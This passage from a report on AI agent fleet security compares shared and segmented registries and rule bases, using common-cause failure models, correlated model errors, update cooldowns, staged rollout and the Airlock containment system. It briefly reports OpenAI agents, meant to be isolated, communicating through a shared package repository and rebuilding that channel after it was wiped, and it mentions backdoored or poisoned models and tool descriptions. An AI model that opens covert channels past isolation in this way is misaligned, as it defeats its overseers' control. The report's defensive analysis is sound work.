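With *p* = 2% and β = 0.2, each store has a 1.6% yearly risk of being compromised independently, and there is a 0.4% yearly risk that a common cause compromises all ten. The chance of ten independent compromises in the same year is negligible, at about 10⁻¹⁸, so the risk of all ten being compromised together is about 0.4%.

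| Number of stores | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.40% |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.40% |

The second store provides nearly all the protection against a total loss. Further stores only shrink a term that is already close to zero, and the probability of a total loss can't fall below β*p*. However many stores the company adds, it can make a total loss at most 1/β times less likely, which is five times here. Halving β would reduce the probability more than adding 990 stores.

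Smaller segments still limit local losses, such as those from one stolen password, but neither they nor voting between replicas helps against a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a system that needs one working channel out of two with one that needs two out of three, and the common-cause term is the same in both.

Shared causes also weaken the financial case for separation. In the earlier example of a $5 million total loss, ten segments with a 5% risk each cut the expected loss from $100,000 a year to $25,000. If β is 0.2, the segments have a 1% chance of all being compromised together, which contributes $50,000 to the expected loss, and independent break-ins contribute $20,000. The total is $70,000, so separation saves $30,000 a year instead of $75,000. If β is above one third, the single store has the lower expected loss.

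Nobody seems to have measured β for registries or rule bases. For industrial safety equipment, the IEC 61508 checklist gives values from 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing devices and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, so 0.2 would be high. But unlike two valves, which wear differently, two copies of a program contain exactly the same flaws. Registries and rule bases also face deliberate attacks. An intruder who finds ten separate passwords too much work will look for the one upstream password that serves all ten segments, which makes β larger than accidents alone would suggest.

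On the other hand, a real common cause can miss some copies, whereas the model assumes that it always makes every copy fail. The March malware, for example, missed more than half of the LiteLLM installations made while it was available.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If identical copies share flaws, one remedy is to have different people write each copy. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well if independently written programs also fail independently.

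Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written by students, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

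Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately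 make the same mistakes there.

The same data also show that diversity helped a great deal. A program picked at random failed on about 702 of the million cases, and a random pair failed together on about 13. Joint failure was therefore about 54 times less likely than failure of a single program, compared with about 1,900 times if the programs had failed independently. The second program in a pair failed in about 2% of the cases where the first did, whereas an identical copy would have failed in all of them. In the beta-factor model, that 2% corresponds to a β of roughly 0.02.

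The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications and doesn't show that N-version programming is ineffective. Supporters of the method attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics of misdescribing what they had done.

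The experiment could detect dependence because the programs failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The refund company likewise couldn't confirm a figure like 10⁻¹⁷ with any practical test. It would have to justify the figure by argument, and the argument would fail if it overlooked a single shared cause.

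All the failures in the experiment were accidents on random inputs. An attacker can search for the inputs on which several versions fail together, so a β of 0.02 is probably too low for deliberate attacks.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A company might give its segments models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' errors are. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

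| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because one wrong option often looks more plausible than the others. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about seven percentage points higher between models from the same company and about eight points higher between models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing old models with better ones may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

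A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. This is especially relevant to segments, because a customer who bought one of each for diversity would have got very little of it, and could not have learned this from the vendors' published descriptions.

Later studies put a number on what a group of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence would predict fewer than one. The study converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ = 0.391, into an effective number of independent judges:

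*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Like the beta-factor model, this formula has an upper limit. With the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

The correlation was even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same questions, so the comparison is rough.

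A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models must have lowered the majority's accuracy somewhat, but 15 models that erred independently would produce a correct majority in about 95% of cases even if each were right only 70% of the time.

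These results matter most where one model checks another. Suppose the refund agents wrongly approve 1% of requests, and a reviewer from another developer also makes the wrong decision on 1%. The reviewer would miss 1 in 100 bad approvals if their errors were independent, but about 40 in 100 with the correlation from the nine-judge study.

Two models can make the same mistakes without sharing a compromise. If an intruder puts a backdoor into one developer's weights, another developer's model won't contain it unless one model was built from the other or both learned from the same poisoned data. Using models from different developers is therefore a good defence against a poisoned repository, but a much weaker one against a misleading tool description, which might fool both models for the same reason.

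### The monoculture debate

Security experts had a similar argument about ordinary computers long before agents existed. They called a population of identical systems a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture. By one count it cites, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because nearly every target had the same flaws. The report distinguishes random faults, which spare machines guard against well, from attacks that spread between identical machines, where each extra copy is another machine to infect. It proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the computers in a critical industry or government. An industry association that had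 long opposed Microsoft published the report, and said in its introduction that it and the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Schneier, who had helped make the argument against software monocultures, later qualified it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. Such differences give less protection to a fleet that shares a registry. The agents load the refund tool on purpose, so a poisoned version doesn't need to get past a firewall.

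Schneier also writes that "two is little better than one", whereas in the beta-factor table most of the benefit comes from adding the second store. Both can be right, because the table covers only the loss of every store, while Schneier also considers partial losses. With two operating systems, an attack on one still hits half the machines, which is a disaster for most companies.

Birman and Schneider (2009) argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual warning about software monoculture is too simple. Their reasoning appears in an earlier report on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers (Schneider, 2008, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*). The report classifies attacks by what they exploit.

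| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of diversity | Example at the refund company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how somebody set up a system | Harmful, because there are more set-ups to get right | One segment's registry accepts uploads from anyone |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Helpful, because each flaw affects fewer systems | A flaw in the registry program lets an intruder in |
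| Trust | One system's trust in another | Harmful, because the intruder can pick the weakest system | Agents in one segment obey messages from another |

The workshop believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration mistakes were the largest source of weaknesses. It therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform computers, have experts configure them well and then add diversity automatically. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so an attack written for one computer would probably crash another instead of taking it over. This kind of diversity places almost no burden on users, but it doesn't always work, and it turns some compromises into outages.

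The cases in this field so far fit the workshop's view of configuration. At Smithery and in the October attack on LiteLLM, most of the exposure came from credentials that gave far more access than they needed to. Ten registries, each with carelessly chosen permissions, would have more such mistakes than a single registry would.

Automatic diversity is less useful against attacks specific to agents. An altered refund limit or a poisoned tool description works wherever the program sits in memory. The workshop's report says that diversity can't protect an interface whose rules are at fault, and that a successful standard is itself a monoculture. MCP is now such a standard. Segments that run different registry programs will still share any weakness in how MCP presents tools to models.

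### What different models and rule engines cost

According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), writing *N* independent versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as writing one, but language models have made each version much cheaper. This removes an old objection about cost, but versions written by the same model may share its mistakes. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that even different models will make some of the same mistakes.

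Knight and Leveson expected companies to duplicate only the most critical functions. At the refund company, that would be the refund limit. The company could buy a second rule engine from another maker, have a different employee write its policies, and release a payment only if both engines approve. An intruder would then need to change two limits. With a 2% yearly risk for each engine and β = 0.2, the yearly chance of losing both is 0.43%. If different software and staff lowered β to 0.02, that chance would be about 0.08%.

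With two engines, an outage of either one stops refunds, and each policy change has to be written and tested twice. If that took a third of a specialist's time, it would cost €45,000 a year at the salary in Goujon's illustrative budget. The second engine might have caught a slip like the one in AWS's published policy, which wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. But it might equally have contained the same slip, because Knight and Leveson give the handling of boundary conditions as their example of a mistake that people tend to repeat independently.

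A company can also choose the differences deliberately. *N-Variant Systems* describes building variants of a program so that no single attack of a given kind works on all of them. This protection doesn't depend on luck or secrecy. A refund company could have one engine check each payment against a limit and another check each agent's daily total against a second limit. A $50,000 refund would break both rules, and if an attacker raised the first limit, the second would still block the refund.

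Using different models adds little to the cost of hardware. Five instances each of two similar-sized models would need the same 20 chips as ten instances of one. But it takes more of people's time, because instructions that work well for one model have to be tested again on the other, and a LoRA adapter trained for one base model won't fit a different one. Quality can suffer too. If the best model mishandles 1% of requests and the second-best 2%, using each for half the fleet raises the average to 1.5%. The company would accept the extra errors every day to protect against a poisoned model that may never arrive, so two models are probably enough for most fleets, and ten would be hard to justify.

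### Finding hidden shared services

A shared service can connect segments that a diagram shows as separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a package repository they all used, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. People who draw the boundaries between segments tend to think about the agents, models and data, and forget the services that every machine uses in the background.

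To find these services, a company can start with one segment and list everything it loads, everything it runs on and everyone who can change it. That includes login systems, build systems, key stores, backups, monitoring software and outside contractors. Each item has its own suppliers, so the list has to continue upstream until it reaches organisations the company can't influence. Once all ten segments have a list, the company can compare them to see which segments depend on each service. Any service that appears on more than one list is a coupling factor.

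Staff will leave some shared services off the list, so the company should check it against records of what the machines connect to. The company can also switch off a suspected shared service in a test environment and see which segments stop working. A service that can change what agents do, such as a build system, deserves more attention than one that can only stop them.

Rausand and Lundteigen recommend giving each known common cause its own probability and using a general allowance for the rest. For the refund company, the result might look like this, with assumed figures:

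| Shared cause | Yearly chance that it compromises all ten segments |
|---|---|
| Publisher of the refund tool | 0.20% |
| Administrators' login system | 0.10% |
| Build system | 0.05% |
| Causes nobody has found | 0.05% |
| Total | 0.40% |

With a 2% risk for each segment, this total corresponds to β = 0.2. The breakdown is more useful than β alone because it shows where to spend money. Separate login systems would remove up to a quarter of the common risk, while an independent review of the refund tool's releases could remove up to half. The last row is a guess, and a company that has never made such a list should choose a much larger number. The list should be stored outside the shared systems it describes, because an intruder could use it to choose targets.

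## Can a fleet be repaired faster than a compromise spreads?

Some shared causes of failure will remain however carefully a company divides its fleet, so it also has to be able to undo a compromise quickly. Supporters of central control consider fast repair the main benefit of a single store, because one edit corrects the refund limit for all 1,000 agents. But an intruder's edit spreads through the same channel just as fast. Whether the company or the intruder benefits more depends on how often agents check for updates, how long a bad version stays in the store and what the agents do with it in the meantime.

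### The update race

Suppose each agent checks the registry for a new version every *T* minutes, and the agents start their cycles at random times. A bad version appears and stays up for *W* minutes. An agent's first check after that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next *T* minutes, and the agent loads the bad version if the check falls within the first *W*. The share of the fleet that loads it is therefore

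min(1, *W*/*T*).

If the bad version is up for 40 minutes, it reaches 667 of the 1,000 refund agents if they check hourly, or 28 if they check daily. Agents get a correction only at their next check, so the average wait is half the interval between checks, which is 30 minutes for hourly checks and 12 hours for daily ones.

Daily checks expose far fewer agents than hourly checks, but they are no safer if harm builds up for as long as an agent runs the bad version. An agent that loads it keeps it until the next check, so hourly checks leave 667 agents running it for an hour each and daily checks leave 28 running it for a day each. Both come to about 670 agent-hours. Checking less often therefore helps against a thief who needs only a moment on each machine to copy its keys, but not against one who skims $200 a day from every agent that has the bad tool.

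A company can avoid this by adopting new versions slowly and withdrawing bad ones fast. Its agents could look for new versions once a day but check a short list of withdrawn versions every five minutes. The bad version would still reach 28 agents, but each would run it for about 22 minutes instead of a day, and the total would fall from 670 agent-hours to about ten. An intruder who took over the list could halt agents or hide a withdrawal, but couldn't make any agent load new code. The agents would also need an earlier version to fall back on, or every withdrawal would cause an outage.

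The formula fails if all the agents check at midnight, because an intruder who learns this can publish at 23:50 and reach the whole fleet. Real attacks also tend to last longer than 40 minutes. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, on npm. *Dependency cooldowns*, a security blog post, puts the release at 22:32 UTC and the first alert to npm at 02:44, with removal within an hour of the alert. In four to five hours, a malicious release can reach every agent that checks hourly and about a fifth of those that check daily.

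### Waiting before adopting a release

A cooldown, or waiting period before new versions are installed, keeps a bad version from reaching anyone if it is taken down before the wait ends. The blog post *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week. A seven-day wait would have stopped those eight.

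A waiting period that stops 80% of attacks can prevent a much smaller share of infections. Suppose the eight short attacks lasted five hours each and the other two lasted for months. Against 1,000 agents that check daily, each short attack would reach 208 agents and each long one would reach all 1,000, for a total of 3,664 infections. The wait would prevent 1,664 of these, or 45%. If the agents checked hourly, all ten attacks would reach the whole fleet and the wait would prevent 80% of infections. So waiting periods help most in fleets that update often.

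Few projects use waiting periods yet. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies up to date. GitHub made a waiting period generally available in July 2025, and Tanaka and colleagues found 135 adopters by the end of April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where they could find one, and about 64% of the general delays were seven days. One project's file appeared to set a four-day delay but used "default" instead of "default-days". Dependabot treated the missing setting as zero, so the project had no protection.

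Some developers object to cooldowns altogether. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages, and *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install first, a problem seen with LiteLLM. The free-rider objection matters little in practice while more than 90% of the projects in the Dependabot study don't wait.

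The delay to legitimate fixes is a more immediate problem. With a seven-day wait and daily checks, a fix takes seven and a half days to arrive on average, instead of 12 hours. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that waiting doesn't protect against accidental flaws such as Spring4Shell, because the vulnerable code is in packages that have already passed any waiting period. For flaws like these, applying the wait to the repair prolongs the exposure. If the company exempts security fixes, somebody other than the publisher has to decide what counts as one, because an intruder with the publisher's password could label malware as an urgent fix.

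### Staged rollout

A company with 1,000 agents can give each release to ten of them first and send it to the other 990 a day later if nothing goes wrong, so it doesn't have to rely on strangers to install it first. The table shows how many agents load a bad release under each arrangement, depending on how long the release stays available.

| Arrangement | Up for 40 minutes | Up for 5 hours | Up for 10 days | Average wait for a fix |
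|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly checks | 667 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| Daily checks | 28 | 208 | 1,000 | 12 hours |
| Hourly checks after a seven-day wait | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 7 days |
| Hourly checks, ten agents a day early | 7 | 10 | 10 if they reveal the fault, otherwise 1,000 | 24 hours |

Staged rollout is the only one of these that can stop a bad release nobody else has noticed, but only if the fault shows up in the first ten agents. A crash would show up at once. A rise in each agent's refunds from $4,000 to $6,000 a day probably would too, since agents normally vary by only about $400. An increase of $200 is harder to detect, because the average of ten agents has a standard error of about $126. The increase is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. The company would have to watch the ten agents for about ten days to be as confident as it would be after one day with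 100 agents.

Intruders can also benefit from delay. Malicious code can stay inactive for its first two weeks, and a model's backdoor can stay inactive until triggered. Either would pass a one-day trial and could also outlast a seven-day wait, unless a researcher found it by reading the code.

Rule changes need staged rollouts as much as software updates do. If the refund company applied each new limit to ten agents first, a fraudulent limit of $50,000 would initially reach only those ten. One $50,000 request to each of them, with a 1% chance of success, gives an expected loss of $5,000, compared with $500,000 for the whole fleet. But an intruder who controls the rollout system can set the first stage to include every agent, so the people who can change a limit shouldn't also be able to change the size of the stages.

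### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The best-measured case of rules reaching a whole fleet at once was an outage, not an attack. The security company CrowdStrike regularly sends files of new detection rules to its sensors, the software that watches customers' computers for intruders. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it at 05:27. Windows machines with a recent sensor crashed if they were online during those 78 minutes and received the file.

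The fault was that rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new rules did need it, and the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that checked new rules also expected 21 values, so it approved the file. Four earlier releases of such rules had worked since March, which added to the company's confidence.

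CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor's own code in stages, first to its staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released rule files without these stages so that it could counter new threats quickly. A customer who stayed a version behind could still receive the faulty rules within minutes. The refund company would repeat this mistake if it tested new tools and models in stages but let every change to the refund limit take effect everywhere at once.

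If the sensors had fetched rules once a day at random times, the faulty file would have reached about 5% of them in the 78 minutes before it was withdrawn. Fast delivery also did more to spread the fault than to repair it. Reverting the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but those that had were already crashing. Recovery took up to ten days, with about 99% of Windows sensors back online by 29 July. Crashes are easy to notice, so a rule published by an intruder to make sensors ignore one kind of malware could have stayed in place much longer.

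CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, collecting data at each stage before continuing. It can roll a change back, and customers can choose when and where rule updates arrive. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed the extra stages as complete in August, less than a month after the outage. Staged releases make customers in the last group wait longer for protection against new threats.

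### Repairing one store or ten

CrowdStrike could withdraw its file in one step because it controlled the only source. The number of stores would also affect repair time at the refund company. Suppose one specialist there needs half an hour to repair a store after discovering a compromise. If all 1,000 agents share a single store, they each wait half an hour, for a total of 500 agent-hours. If they are split into ten equal segments, each with its own store, a break-in at one segment delays only 100 agents, for a total of 50 agent-hours. But if a shared cause compromises all ten stores, the specialist needs five hours to repair them one at a time. The average agent then waits 2 hours 45 minutes, and the total is 2,750 agent-hours.

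If each store has a 2% yearly risk of compromise, and a fifth of that risk comes from causes that hit all ten segments together, repair takes an expected 10 agent-hours a year for the single store and 19 for the segments. On this measure, then, the supporters of central control are right. Of the 19 agent-hours, 8 come from separate break-ins and 11 from shared causes.

Their advantage disappears if the company can repair all ten segments at once, because the segments' total then also falls to 10. But that requires software that can change all ten stores, which brings back a single point of compromise. A company can reduce this danger by limiting the software to withdrawing versions or restoring old ones that staff have approved. An intruder could then bring back an old flaw or stop the fleet, but couldn't introduce anything new.

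### When agents have already acted

Withdrawing a bad component doesn't undo what agents did with it. Refunds have already gone out, the thief still has the keys, and other agents may be working from false information. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents turned a package repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

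The Airlock system is designed to stop the consequences of a fault without stopping everything else. Each machine runs a program that holds the agents' credentials and records every message, file and action that passes through it. A central coordinator combines these records into a provenance graph, which shows which task used which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator uses the graph to mark as tainted every task that used the output, then every task that used those tasks' results, and so on.

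Airlock can respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every tainted task. The "optimized cut" leaves tainted tasks running where it can, and searches for the set of restrictions that blocks every path from a tainted task to a protected action, such as a payment, with the least estimated disruption to healthy work. The coordinator counts a restriction only if it can take effect in time, which under the default settings means the action must be more than 450 milliseconds away. The coordinator first applies broader restrictions than necessary, waits for every machine to confirm them, and then lifts the ones it doesn't need.

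One test used a smart home. A planner gave an assistant a device schedule with one wrong entry. The assistant answered users' requests and sometimes operated a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent ran other devices without reading the schedule. When the alert came late, 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 would follow, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert.

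| Response to the late alert | Further wrong lamp commands | Tainted answers to users | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

No response to the late alert produced a correct answer. Blocking the schedule achieved nothing, because the assistant already had it in memory. Full quarantine and shutting down the whole team both stopped the wrong commands, but left users without any answers. The optimized cut let the assistant keep answering, but its answers still relied on the bad schedule.

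The ranking reversed when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. Just blocking the schedule then kept all 45 answers correct, while both versions of Airlock averaged nine. So the best repair is to withdraw the source before an agent reads it, and tracing matters when that happens too late.

Airlock did better in workflows where some branches had never touched the bad data. Across 54 runs with seven agents each, blocking the faulty agent's output prevented all further tainted actions in three runs, stopping its team did so in 15, and both versions of Airlock did so in all 54. Stopping everything downstream of the fault also worked every time, but it preserved a median of 38% of the healthy work, compared with 83% for full quarantine and 100% for the optimized cut. In a test with language models preparing meeting rooms from a corrupted calendar, the optimized cut let the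 assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine left all six unanswered.

These results assume that every action passes through Airlock's recording programs and that the alert names the true source. In each of 36 runs where the alert named only a symptom, the coordinator ranked the symptom first and the real source second. Airlock also can't reverse an action that has already happened.

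For a compromise, Airlock's most important assumption is that nobody attacks Airlock itself. Zhan and colleagues designed it for corrupted data and malfunctioning agents, and they treat the coordinator as trusted. But the coordinator is also a shared component, and an intruder who controlled it could freeze healthy agents or release tainted ones. A company that installs such a system to limit how far a compromise of its registry spreads therefore has a second central service to guard.

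The coordinator is also too slow for a fleet of 1,000. In a stress test with 63 agents, records reached it so late that it prevented all further tainted actions in only one of 22 runs, although it never wrongly declared a fault contained. Zhan and colleagues put the current limit at roughly ten agents on three machines. Even a faster coordinator would help little if every refund agent had loaded a poisoned tool, because the trace would mark all 1,000. If daily checks had limited the tool to 28 agents, the other 972 could keep working.

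### Who can revoke

All these repairs need someone with the authority to make them. Reid and colleagues divide agent deployments into three tiers by who governs them.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Who can stop a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation, throughout the system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them |
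| Open environment | No common authority | Each for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |

The refund company is in the first tier and can stop any of its agents, but it still has to design its system to do so. Reid and colleagues warn that in long chains of delegation, revoking a permission has to interrupt tasks already running. Checking permissions only when a task starts isn't enough. Shutting down an agent should also shut down any agents it started, which may otherwise keep running unsupervised. A time limit on each agent stops any that the shutdown misses. None of this helps if staff forget to act, as happened with LiteLLM's master key.

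Under federated governance, a revocation may come too late to reverse what another organisation has already relied on. In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, the buyer notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to withdraw, though both slow trading. Federation members can also agree in advance on automatic pauses and a joint response to incidents.

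In an open environment, no one is in a position to make such an agreement. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with the compromised community tool server whose instructions reach agents at dozens of unrelated organisations. Besides vetting and signatures, they want registry operators to withdraw bad tools quickly enough for the news to reach the agents. They also want agents to treat tool output as untrusted and keep logs that let investigators from different organisations reconstruct what happened.

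These measures would help, but an operator can remove a tool only from its own registry and can't make other registries delete their copies. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has built a way to halt or roll back a failure across registries run by different operators. No standards body has brought the operators together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after halting a system that others depend on.

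Identity credentials have a similar gap, because only a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, so containing a compromise again depends on whether they expire before it spreads. If credentials last an hour, one that should be revoked stays usable for another 30 minutes on average. A fleet of 1,000 agents then needs 24,000 renewals a day, and an outage at the issuer stops every agent within the hour. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal suits long-running agents poorly.

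If the refund company used the compromised tool server, it couldn't withdraw the tool from anyone else's agents, but it could block its own agents from using it. If all 1,000 of them reach outside tools through one gateway, a single rule there would block them all at once.
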